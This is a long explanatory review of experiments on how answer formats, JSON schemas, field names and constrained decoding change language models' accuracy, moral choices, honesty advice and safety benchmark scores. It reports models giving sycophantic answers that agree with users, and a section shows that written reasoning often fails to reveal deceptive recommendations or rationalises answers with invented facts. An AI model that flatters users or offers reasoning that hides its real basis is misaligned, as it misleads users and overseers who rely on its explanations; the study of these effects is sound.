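| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Truncation is a simpler explanation than capacity for most of Haiku's loss. Nearly half of its JSON replies were cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku solved 84.0 percent, slightly more than with the detailed prose prompt. GPT-4o mini's replies never reached the limit, and raising it barely changed the model's score, so its loss is better evidence for Fan's capacity explanation.

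The size of the schema also mattered. GPT-4o mini solved 58 percent of the problems with a single reasoning field, 47 percent with a medium schema and 36 percent with the long one. The schemas differ in length, number of fields and nesting, so it is unclear which of these lowered the score.

Capacity is hard to measure independently of the losses it is meant to explain. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy on the task does not predict which model will lose more accuracy. Fan notes that Sonnet's solutions were much shorter, with a median of 94 tokens compared with Haiku's 665. Fan also measured capacity by each model's accuracy on other difficult tests. Across 16 combinations of model and test, lower capacity tended to come with larger losses, but the rank correlation was moderate, at 0.50.

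Sonnet's apparent immunity is also uncertain. Sonnet scored 60 and 63 percent in two later repetitions with the long schema, compared with 93 percent in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable. But a real format effect would also produce a drop only with the long schema.

For the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the long schema lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on 133 competition problems. This net loss of seven problems could be due to chance. With extended thinking on, Opus solved 94.7 percent in JSON.

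### What the 48 scenarios were

Yuan and colleagues report that structured output had "no causal impact" on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight datasets, which makes 24 comparisons, and counted each one twice, once at the 5 percent significance level and once at 10 percent.

The five scenarios with an effect come from three comparisons:

| Task and format | Accuracy in free text | Accuracy in the format | Significant at |
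|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects, JSON | 99.2% | 96.5% | 5% and 10% |
| Joining last letters, YAML | 94.0% | 97.7% | 5% and 10% |
| Computer code, YAML | 83.1% | 79.1% | 10% only |

At the 10 percent threshold, 24 comparisons would produce two or three false positives on average if format had no effect. These results are therefore compatible with no effect, but they do not prove that there is none. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25 percent in free text and 33 percent in JSON. That difference was not statistically significant, though a real effect of eight percentage points would matter in practice.

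The statistical test also measures only net accuracy, so it does not show that GPT-4o gave the same answers in every format.

Yuan and colleagues requested the formats in these tests but did not enforce them, and their template put a reasoning field before the answer. GPT-4o also scored above 85 percent in free text on four of the eight datasets, which left little room for improvement. In a further test on small models, format had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. The reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

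The apparently conflicting findings of Fan, Lee and Yuan are largely consistent once we consider the differences in models, schemas and tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that a simple template had little effect on GPT-4o. In Fan's experiment, GPT-4o likewise lost no accuracy with one reasoning field, but it lost about 14 points with the long schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 also lost no accuracy with the simple schemas that Lee and colleagues used or with Fan's single reasoning field. Its accuracy fell sharply only when a long schema was combined with a short output limit. The open-weight models that lost accuracy even with simple schemas were mostly small and were working on hard problems, as we would expect from Fan's explanation.

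The experiments do not establish how much of the performance loss comes from requesting a format and how much comes from enforcing it. The split varies by model, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 nano show, so developers can find out only by testing their intended model with and without enforcement.

### Deciding before or after giving reasons

In moral dilemmas, reasoning can change a model's decision or its *justification*, the reasons it gives. For example, only the justification changes if a model denies a refund in both formats but cites the policy in one and fairness to other customers in the other.

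*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) measured both, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. Some prompts told the models to reason step by step before deciding, and others told them to decide first and then give their reasons.

The researchers measured decisions by how often the models saved the larger group in dilemmas with groups of unequal size. A model choosing at random would score about 0.5. The order of reasoning and decision changed what the models chose. They averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

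Another model sorted the reasons in the justifications into two kinds. Consequentialist reasons appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution. Deontological reasons appeal to rules and duties, such as treating everyone equally. The score is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. It was 0.05, an almost even split, when the models reasoned first, and 0.23 when they explained a decision they had already made.

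Models that decided first saved the larger group less often but appealed more to outcomes in their explanations. Someone who read only the explanations might conclude that deciding first makes models more concerned with saving lives, although their choices show the reverse.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models deciding first rely on learned associations with traits such as age or status, then build an outcome-based case for the result. Their averages cannot confirm this, partly because the justification score includes dilemmas with equal groups, which the decision score leaves out. Deciding first and reasoning first also led to different decisions, so some of the difference in reasons may arise because the models were defending different choices. Comparing only replies with the same decision would show whether the justification changed independently of the decision.

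Other experiments also suggest measuring a model's choices separately from the reasons it gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rates moral arguments on a scale of moral development from psychology and finds that some models justify lower-stage choices with arguments from the highest stages. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examines choices between risky options. When the prompt also asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models chose more like the rational agent of economic theory. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made largely the same choices whatever explanation the prompt requested.

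### Reasoning and honest recommendations

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes models more likely to recommend honesty when it has a downside. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would mean losing a raise of between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars. The model must recommend option A or B, one honest and the other deceptive.

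The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the probabilities of the two letters either immediately after the dilemma or after the model reasoned. Without reasoning, the open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families favored the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in all three families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but its thinking level made almost no difference.

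Part of this effect comes from reduced position bias. The models tended to favor whichever option came last, and reasoning increased honesty more when that was the deceptive option. But reasoning also increased honesty in nearly all cases when the honest option came last, so reduced position bias doesn't explain the whole effect.

These results are about the advice a model gives to a user. They do not show that the model itself would be more honest after reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how it would act under stress.

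The researchers think the content of the reasoning explains only part of its effect. They found that rewording the dilemma, sampling another reply or adding noise to the model's internal activity reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. In their view, honest answers are more stable, and writing any deliberation gives the model a chance to settle on one. However, the models recommended honesty more often to begin with, so random disturbances would tend to reverse deceptive answers more often anyway.

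*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides evidence that content matters too. It studies models that, under pressure, choose options they judge to be wrong. Before choosing, the models either considered what was at stake or did an unrelated task. Considering the stakes reduced the probability of the wrong option to about 30 percent of its level after the unrelated task in Llama 3.1, and to about 72 percent in OLMo 3. The two tasks were equally long, so the additional text alone cannot explain the difference.

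A shift in the average recommendation does not make individual verdicts reliable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that explicit deliberation makes moral verdicts only somewhat more stable under changes to the scenario that are meant not to affect the verdict.

### Whether the written reasons explain the decision

Reasoning that comes before the answer can influence the decision but may not. In the honesty experiment, researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash a Gemma model's reasoning with the final recommendation removed and asked it to predict that recommendation. Half of the samples ended in honest advice and half in deceptive advice. Gemini correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations and 53 percent of the deceptive ones.

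The reasoning was more informative than the researchers suggest when they describe the second figure as no better than chance. Gemini predicted deception for only about 3 percent of the honest samples, so its predictions of deception were right about 95 percent of the time. The text often made a deceptive ending predictable, but a person checking the reasoning would still have missed nearly half of the deceptive recommendations, many of which followed what read like a balanced list of pros and cons.

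For the models and datasets tested in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple linear measurement of a model's internal activity could predict its final answer before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the activity along the direction used for the measurement could change the answer, which suggests that activity along this direction helps cause it. When the shift led a model to a wrong answer, its written reasoning sometimes included invented facts that supported the answer, or premises that did not imply it. A `reason` field placed before `decision` can therefore contain an argument for a verdict that the model was already likely to give.

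## Format as a control lever

Developers and researchers can also use format as a *control lever*, a setting they change on purpose to move a model's behavior in a direction they want. The shop could add "ask for a photo" to the permitted verdicts, put `reason` before `decision`, or rename `decision` to `decision_under_30_day_policy`. Each change is a small edit to the schema and leaves the model untouched.

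People use output format as a control lever for three purposes. *Nudging* makes some answers more likely while leaving all of them possible, and it succeeds if choices move as intended on average. *Ruling out* removes an answer from those the model can give, and it succeeds only if that answer never appears. *Scoring* produces answers that a program can count, which researchers need when an experiment generates thousands of replies. A scoring format should not change the model's choices.

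### Cost and reach compared with other levers

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) divides methods for controlling a model in use into two groups. One group changes the input, for example by adding instructions or examples. The other, *activation steering*, alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Format requests, field names and schema descriptions belong with the input methods, because the model reads them as text. Constrained decoding acts on the probabilities after the model has computed them, so it fits neither group. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further.

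| Lever | Access needed | How to undo it | Can the model still give the unwanted answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's training service | Go back to the earlier model | Yes |
| Activation steering | The model's internals | Switch it off | Yes |
| Written instruction | Public interface | Delete the instruction | Yes |
| Format request or schema wording | Public interface | Restore the old wording | Yes |
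| Enforced schema | Public interface that supports it | Omit it from the next request | No, if the schema excludes that answer |

Enforcing a schema adds little overhead. Anthropic states that the first request with a new schema takes longer because the service has to compile the grammar, which it then keeps for 24 hours after the last use. The system prompt that the service adds uses a few tokens per request.

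A developer can combine an enforced schema with fine-tuning, but according to OpenAI, the schema cannot enforce text patterns, numerical limits or list lengths on its fine-tuned models.

Written instructions can express much more than a schema can. The instruction "Approve only if the fault was present on delivery" depends on facts about the headphones, which no grammar can check. But the model may not follow an instruction, even one that concerns only the form of the answer.

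*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often nine OpenAI and Anthropic models gave invalid replies when the prompt included a schema but nothing enforced it. Software checked each reply and, if it was invalid, returned the error to the model for up to three more attempts. The share of attempts that failed ranged from 3.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

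Haiku's figure partly reflects how it wrapped its replies. All 475 of its first attempts put the JSON inside a code block, which the checking software rejected. Removing the code-block markers would have made 45 percent of its wrapped replies valid. Retrying fixed most of the failures, and Haiku completed 142 of 166 runs, but it needed about nine attempts per completed run, when three valid replies would have been enough.

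Verma counted 1,126 failures, of which only 8 were mainly due to a value outside a fixed list. So on ordinary tasks, models rarely leave a list that the prompt tells them to use, and enforcing the list mostly guarantees what they would usually do anyway. Enforcement matters more when the list has no truthful option, as in Usman's experiment, where two Claude models broke the schema instead of inventing data.

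Commercial services expose only some of the controls that open-weight models allow. According to an essay that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished in 2026, constrained decoding could enforce XML or even legal chess moves, but most providers restrict it to JSON. For example, *OutputFormat* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes its parameters as a way "to control the model's response" and accepts only a JSON schema. Providers can also withdraw controls. Anthropic used to let developers write the opening words of a reply for the model to continue, but according to the essay, it dropped this feature starting with its Claude 4.6 models.

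### What ruling out guarantees

OpenAI's developer guide promotes this use, telling developers they need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". If the shop's list contains "approve", "deny" and "escalate", the mask gives every other value a probability of zero. The model then can't output "approve double", even if a customer writes a cleverly worded email, the model's preferences change, or the model misunderstands the rule.

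Besides refusals and replies that hit the length limit, the one small exception is capitalization. Anthropic warns that its models may change the capitalization of a listed value, for example returning "Conversation Topic 3" when the list contains "Conversation topic 3". It advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values and to avoid values that differ only in capitalization.

The model can still choose the wrong value from the list. OpenAI notes that the model always tries to follow the schema, so it may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. An email asking about the shop's opening hours would still produce "approve", "deny" or "escalate". OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values in such cases, but the schema has to allow them. Because OpenAI's enforced schemas require every field, the developer has to permit null explicitly.

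One of Verma's examples shows how a valid answer can still be a poor one. The schema required identifiers that begin with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model gave an address the identifier `888_7th_avenue`. A mask would have forced the identifier to start with a letter, but both `building_888_7th_avenue` and `seventh_avenue_888` would then be valid. If the model chose differently on different days, the database would store one building under two names.

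The guarantee also covers only the rules that the provider's schema language can express. Suppose the shop wants to limit refunds to 59 dollars. OpenAI lets a schema set a maximum for a number, but Anthropic does not, so a shop using Claude has to check the amount after the model writes it. Verma notes that the decoder cannot enforce rules that compare two fields, such as a rule that the refund must not exceed the recorded price, because JSON Schema, the standard both companies use, cannot express them.

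Anthropic's enforced schemas also don't support limits on text length. In all 24 of Haiku's runs that failed permanently, the last error was a text that was too long. Enforcement would have removed the code blocks, but the shop's software would still have had to handle the overlong texts.

### Changing the name of one field

Le provides the clearest test of a nudge, because the experiment changes only the name of a field. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters solved mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and Math500 (harder competition problems). Constrained decoding made them answer in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field accepted the same text throughout, but was called either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

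A field name appears in two places, the schema shown in the prompt and the schema that the decoder enforces. Le tested the long name in neither place, only in the enforced schema, only in the prompt, and in both. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved when the software always took the most probable token.

| Model | Neither | Enforced name only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
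| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 79.38 | 77.63 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 |

Changing only the enforced name raised Qwen2.5-7B from 81.27 to 89.08 percent and lowered Llama-3.2-3B from 60.50 to 48.45. On GSM8K, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect excluded zero for all seven models, with five gains and two losses. The evidence from Math500 is weaker, since only two of the seven effects were clearly different from zero. Both were losses, including a 17.8-point drop for the DeepSeek model.

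### Why the effects did not add up

If the two copies of the instruction acted independently, using both would produce the sum of their separate effects. Le measures the departure from that sum as

interaction = both − enforced name only − prompt only + neither

For Qwen2.5-7B, the enforced name alone added 7.81 points and the prompt alone added 2.88. Together they would have added 10.69 if their effects were additive. They added 6.83, an interaction of about −3.9, so the second copy of the instruction was partly redundant.

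Llama-3.2-3B behaved very differently. The enforced name alone lowered its score by 12.05 points and the prompt alone raised it by 2.96, which add up to a loss of about 9 points. Using both raised the score by 7.96 points, an interaction of about +17.

Le interprets positive interactions as synergy between the two copies, but they could also come from mismatched field names. When the long name appears in only one place, the prompt shows the model one name and the decoder forces it to write another. The names match only when the long name is in both places or neither, so the interaction also measures how much a mismatch hurts accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B may have done badly because the decoder forced a different name from the one in the prompt, not because the long name was a bad instruction. When the prompt already contained the long name, enforcing it in the decoder as well raised accuracy from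 63.46 to 68.46 percent.

Most developers send a single schema, so the prompt and the decoder use the same name, and the comparison relevant to them is between "neither" and "both". On GSM8K, six of the seven models gained between 3.3 and 14.3 points, and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.0. On Math500, six gained between 1.0 and 5.6 points, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost 3.8. Le does not give confidence intervals for these differences, and some of the smaller ones could be due to chance. Still, they support the lever more than the mixed results from changing only the enforced name.

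The direction of an effect can also depend on how the software picks tokens. Le repeated the experiment three times with random sampling. The effect of the enforced name on GSM8K stayed almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B (+7.9) and Llama-3.2-3B (−13.6), but changed from +6.4 to −13.4 for the DeepSeek model.

Le also derives a condition under which a better field name remains better when the decoder masks tokens. Let R be the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a model would get after a given field name without masking. Let D be the total of log(1/Z) over the tokens that fill the field, averaged over replies, where Z is the feasible mass. Masking can change the average score by at most √(D/2), so the new name is certain to stay ahead if

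R(new) − R(old) > √(D(new)/2) + √(D(old)/2)

The condition is strict. If the new name is 8 points better without masking and D is the same for both names, D must be below 0.0032, so the mask can discard only about 0.3 percent of the probability over the whole field. An advantage can survive without meeting the condition, and Le did not measure D, so the formula cannot explain why one model gained and another lost. The formula also applies to random sampling, whereas the main experiments always took the most probable token.

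Le tried only one alternative to `steps`, and it differs in length as well as meaning. Testing a long but irrelevant name would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction. Le's alternative may also be unsuitable for some commercial models. Anthropic warns that its models may refuse a request if a field asks for step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

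### Instructions in schema descriptions

A schema can also contain descriptions that explain what belongs in a field. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested whether instructions in these descriptions influence models as much as instructions in the prompt. Six GPT and Claude models, in ten configurations, sorted 48 workplace messages into four kinds of argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had invented names such as "tomil", so the models needed the definitions to know what they meant.

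Moving the definitions from the schema to the system prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77 to 90 percent and that of GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 80 to 91 percent. In the other eight configurations, accuracy differed by less than two points.

Lin then kept the correct definitions in the system prompt but swapped them in the schema, so that each category had another category's definition. Scores for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100 to 73 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5 to 7 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so Haiku was mostly following the wrong definitions rather than answering at random because of the contradiction.

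GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent with the definitions in either the system prompt or the schema, so an ordinary test would find no problem. But if the shop later changed its return policy in the prompt and forgot to update the description in the schema, some decisions could follow the old policy. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place, by default the system prompt.

The test is small, so a 12-point gap amounts to about six messages. Lin also found no reliable effect of placement in additional experiments with several fields.

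### Moving the answer-only instruction

An instruction about only the form of the answer can also nudge a model's decision. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how irrelevant text affects decisions. In one task, an arts center has a new way of folding greeting cards, and the model must choose between trying it on ten sets first and using it on all eighty. Before the question, the model reads a report about new procedures at other workshops, which either failed after a promising start or kept working. The report contains nothing about greeting cards, but reports of failure made the models more cautious and reports of success made them less cautious.

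In 24 such tasks, the researchers put the instruction to answer only with the option label at the end of the question, put it in a higher-priority message (system or developer), or left it out. The table shows how much the reports changed the share of less cautious choices, in percentage points, averaged over five open-weight models and two label styles.

| Position of the answer-only instruction | After reports of failure | After reports of success |
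|---|---|---|
| End of the question | −20.2 | +22.5 |
| Higher-priority message | −12.7 | +24.1 |
| No such instruction | −9.3 | +18.1 |

Moving the instruction from the question to the higher-priority message reduced the shift toward caution by about 7.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 5.0 to 10.1) but did not reduce the shift in the other direction. Leaving the instruction out produced the smallest shifts. The decoder allowed only the two labels in every condition, so the position of the instruction changed how the models chose between the same two labels.

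Zheng and colleagues also told the models to evaluate external information critically. This reduced the shift toward caution from 14.1 to 8.9 points, averaged over all the formats. Moving a sentence about answer format had roughly as large an effect as this instruction, which addressed the problem directly.

Neither reduction proves that the models used information better. The instruction to be critical narrowed the gap because it made the models more cautious when they had read no report. After reports of failure, they were also slightly more cautious than without the instruction. Zheng and colleagues call this *baseline-induced pseudo-robustness*. Their results for the answer-only instruction could have the same flaw, because they report only the difference from the baseline in each format, not the baselines themselves.

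### Formats that make answers easy to score

Researchers commonly add the answer-only instruction so that a program can read and score the replies. In this experiment, putting it at the end of the question more than doubled the measured shift toward caution.

Scoring formats are popular because they save a lot of work. For the commercial models, Zheng and colleagues enforced a schema with a single required field, `choice`, that accepted only "(A)" or "(B)". Every reply could be counted without interpreting prose, which gave 2,880 choices per condition for each GPT model.

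With open-weight models, researchers can avoid sampling altogether. In several of their other experiments, Zheng and colleagues computed the probability P of each complete label and converted the two into a share:

share of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

This calculation is often impossible with commercial models. According to the essay that O'Reilly republished, Anthropic has never provided token probabilities, and OpenAI no longer provides them for its GPT-5 models.

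The formula leaves out the probability of all other answers. In the earlier refund example, the share for approval is 67 percent, although the two verdicts together had a probability of only 0.30. A model that gave "approve" 0.67 and "deny" 0.33 would get the same score, although it is much more likely to answer "approve". Recording the sum P(A) + P(B) alongside the share would distinguish the two models.

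### How much the lever can achieve

A format change can help as much as switching to a better model. With the long field name enforced, Qwen2.5-7B solved more GSM8K problems than Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model twice its size, did with `steps`. In Lin's experiment, requiring a reasoning field before the label raised GPT-4.1 from 77 to 98 percent, close to the 100 percent that GPT-5.5 reached without the field. The five configurations Lin tested this way gained between 15 and 24 points, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own thinking switched on, which rose from 82 to 99 percent.

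A developer can make these one-line edits without training data or access to the weights. OpenAI used the same order in an example when it introduced enforced schemas in 2024, putting a list of `steps` before the `final_answer`.

A schema can also influence a model's choice while ruling out some actions entirely. The shop could require a reason before the verdict, include "escalate" as an option, and leave any action it never wants off the list of allowed verdicts. Its software can then check that every verdict is on the list. Telling the model in the prompt never to take an action doesn't provide this assurance, because the shop learns that the instruction failed only when the model disobeys it.

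The main objection to nudging is that nobody can yet predict which way a given model will move, but developers can find out by testing it. Lin estimates that 48 requests with consistent definitions and 48 with conflicting ones are enough to show whether a model follows its schema descriptions.

A test that small can detect only large effects. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, Le's confidence interval for Qwen2.5-7B's 7.8-point gain extends about two points on either side. With 100 problems, it would extend about seven points, which is barely narrow enough to detect that gain and far too wide to detect the 3.2 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost. Even a test of a thousand cases per version takes little work compared with preparing data for fine-tuning. The developer should run it with the same sampling settings as the finished product, given how the DeepSeek model's result reversed, and repeat it whenever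 the provider changes the model. Such a test measures average performance, and safety requires a higher standard.

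## How answer format changes measured safety

Developers often judge a model's safety by its score on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that test for faults such as social bias or flattery. Many are multiple-choice, but people mostly talk to models in free text. A multiple-choice score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in free text.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this by giving five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. The models were the February 2026 versions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. A program scored the letters, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open answers. Three of the five sets of questions measure safety:

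- **Bias:** a short story mentions two people from different social groups, and the question asks, for example, which of them was reckless. In about half the stories, nothing settles the matter, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.
- **Sycophancy:** a user describes their views and asks for the model's opinion on a disputed question. The safe answer is the one that does not simply agree with the user.
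- **Truthfulness:** the question invites a popular misconception.

The other two sets are controls that test knowledge, one about AI systems and one about general subjects.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
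| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

*Share of safe answers, or of correct answers for the controls.*

Most of the difference on bias comes from stories that don't give enough information to answer the question. On those, the models gave the safe answer about 76 percent of the time with answer options and 99 percent without. Gringras's explanation is that the open format lets a model express uncertainty that multiple choice suppresses. But the benchmark's options include one such as "Not answerable", so the models could have answered honestly, unlike with Usman's required fields, which had no honest value. In about a quarter of cases, they named a person instead. Listing the names as possible answers probably makes a model more likely to pick one.

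The experiment varied only whether the answer options were present, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from their order or their letters. Huang separated the effects of order and letters for moral dilemmas.

Format also changed how the models compared with one another. With options, their scores on bias ranged from 78.3 to 86.7 percent. Without options, all five scored at least 97.5. On sycophancy, the best model changed:

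| Model | Not sycophantic, multiple choice | Not sycophantic, open question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

A developer looking for the least sycophantic model would choose GPT-5.2 from the first column and Opus from the second.

The open format also lets models discuss both sides without choosing, which the two options do not allow. In a check of 20 open answers that the judge had scored as not sycophantic, 13 took an independent position, five gave a balanced analysis and two hedged. If those proportions hold generally, about 35 percent of all open answers took a clearly independent position, barely more than the 33.7 percent in multiple choice. The estimate is rough because it rests on 20 answers, but it suggests that much of the rise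 may come from balanced answers, not from models disagreeing with users more often. Whether a balanced answer is as safe as an independent one depends on the question.

### Whether the judge was too lenient

The higher scores for open answers could also come from how they were graded. A program checks multiple-choice answers for the right letter, but Gemini judges the open answers and may give credit for unclear ones. Gringras's main reply is that if Gemini were lenient toward open answers in general, scores on the two factual controls should have risen too, but one stayed about the same and the other fell.

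This rules out a large, uniform leniency, but not a smaller or more selective one. Removing the options makes general knowledge questions harder, because the model can no longer recognize the right answer among them. The real drop could therefore be larger than 9.2 points, with some leniency offsetting part of it. Some of these questions also made less sense without their options. On the 29 of 50 that passed a check for this problem, the drop was 6.0 points.

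The control about AI systems seems to be very small, which limits its value as a cleaner test even though its score barely moved. The 220-question total and the published percentages are consistent only if this set has about ten questions, which gives 100 answers per format. Even if those answers were independent, the difference of −1.0 would be uncertain by about 12 points either way. Also, a judge that is strict about facts may still be generous when deciding whether an opinion flatters the user.

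In a more informative, direct check of the judge, GPT-5.2 rescored 200 open answers and matched Gemini's ratings on 182. Gemini had rated 13 answers safe that GPT-5.2 rated unsafe, and the reverse happened five times, so Gemini was about four points more lenient. Correcting this would lower the open scores and shrink the gaps, although Gringras writes that it would strengthen the finding.

Leniency by Gemini would not shrink all the gaps equally. Eleven of the 18 disagreements between the two judges were about a refusal test that the format comparison did not include. The other seven involved one of 50 answers about bias, one of 50 about truthfulness and five of 50 about sycophancy. If Gemini was wrongly lenient in all seven, the gaps would still be about 14 points on bias, 4 on truthfulness and 10 on sycophancy. Leniency therefore can't explain the result on bias, though it might explain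 up to half of the result on sycophancy. The gap on truthfulness is the least certain because it was small to begin with and seems to rest on about 30 questions.

No person checked the judge's scores in these tests. The paper's main text describes an "expert manual audit" of 30 open answers about bias, which found no lenient scores, but the auditor was Claude Opus 4.6, according to an appendix. GPT-5.2 is also one of the five tested models.

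### A scaffold that dropped the options

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a blog post about the study, Gringras says he found the format effect by accident. He had set out to test *scaffolds*, software that splits, routes or reviews a model's work. His main experiment added Gemini 3 Pro to the five models and collected 62,808 answers on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal. The refusal test checks whether a model declines harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. It uses free text, while the other three use multiple choice.

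The models gave safe answers 72.8 percent of the time when called directly, without a scaffold. A scaffold that made the model reason in a loop and another that added a critic each changed this rate by less than one percentage point. A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points to 65.5 percent, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Map-reduce uses one call to the model to split a question into smaller ones, separate calls to answer those, and a final call to combine the results. Suppose the shop asks whether to approve a refund, deny it or ask for a photo. The scaffold may split this into "How long is the return period?" and "Does a fault on delivery change the rule?" The prompts for these smaller questions don't mention that asking for a photo is an option.

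Gringras traced 1,285 calls from 450 questions. At most 4 percent of the calls that handled the smaller questions included the answer options. He then changed the scaffold to include the options in every call and tested it on questions about bias and truthfulness.

| Model | Called directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% (71 to 104) |
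| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% (47 to 100) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% (49 to 83) |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% (20 to 58) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | – |

Restoring the options recovered 40 to 89 percent of the loss in four models. In Llama, which had lost little, it lowered the score further. The range covers only two of the four tests, so it does not show what share of the overall 7.3-point loss restoring the options would recover.

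The fix is easy and worth making for anyone who runs such a scaffold. It is less clear as evidence about format, because a list of options also gives each call information about which answers are under consideration. Passing on the same candidate answers in an ordinary sentence, without letters, would show whether the calls needed the format or only the content.

Longer reasoning probably did not cause the loss. On a separate set of 200 questions, Gringras had five models reason at length without splitting the task. Their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

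### Why losing the options lowered the score

These results seem to contradict each other. The models scored as safer when the questions had no options, yet a scaffold that dropped the options made them score as less safe. The results for each test help to explain this:

| Test | Open question instead of multiple choice | Map-reduce instead of a direct call |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +16.2 | about −8 |
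| Truthfulness | +5.7 | −19.5 |
| Sycophancy | +19.6 | +2.5 |
| Refusal | not tested | about +5 |

*Change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.*

A multiple-choice question remains multiple-choice under map-reduce. The intermediate calls don't include the options, but the final call must still pick a letter, and the program scores that letter. In an open question, the model answers in its own words, and the judge accepts "the story doesn't say".

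The truthfulness score fell from 83.1 to 63.6 percent. Gringras attributes this to the models having to recall facts in the intermediate calls instead of recognizing them in the list of options. But the models scored 85.0 percent without options when they received the whole question, so the drop more likely comes from splitting the question or from matching the pieces to an answer letter afterwards.

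In the bias runs, the share of DeepSeek's answers that followed a stereotype rose from 2.5 to 29.5 percent. Gringras suggests that calls that would have expressed uncertainty had to answer with a letter instead. That can't be the whole explanation if the final call still included the option "Not answerable". The bias runs used the same scaffold as the sycophancy runs, in which the final call received the full original question. Perhaps the smaller questions, such as "Which of the two was careless?", already implied that there was an answer.

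Gringras concludes that the scaffold result and the format result reflect the same problem. They are related, since both scores depend on whether the model sees the answer options. But a general shift from multiple choice to free text can't explain both results, because open questions raised the truthfulness score and map-reduce lowered it.

He also ran the 220 questions through map-reduce, and within each format the scores typically stayed within two points of those from direct calls. He concludes that the scaffold has no effect once the format is constant. This result is hard to reconcile with the 7.3-point drop, which also came largely from multiple-choice questions in map-reduce, so a similar loss should have appeared here. The experiment that restored the options is better evidence because it changed one feature of the scaffold and measured the result.

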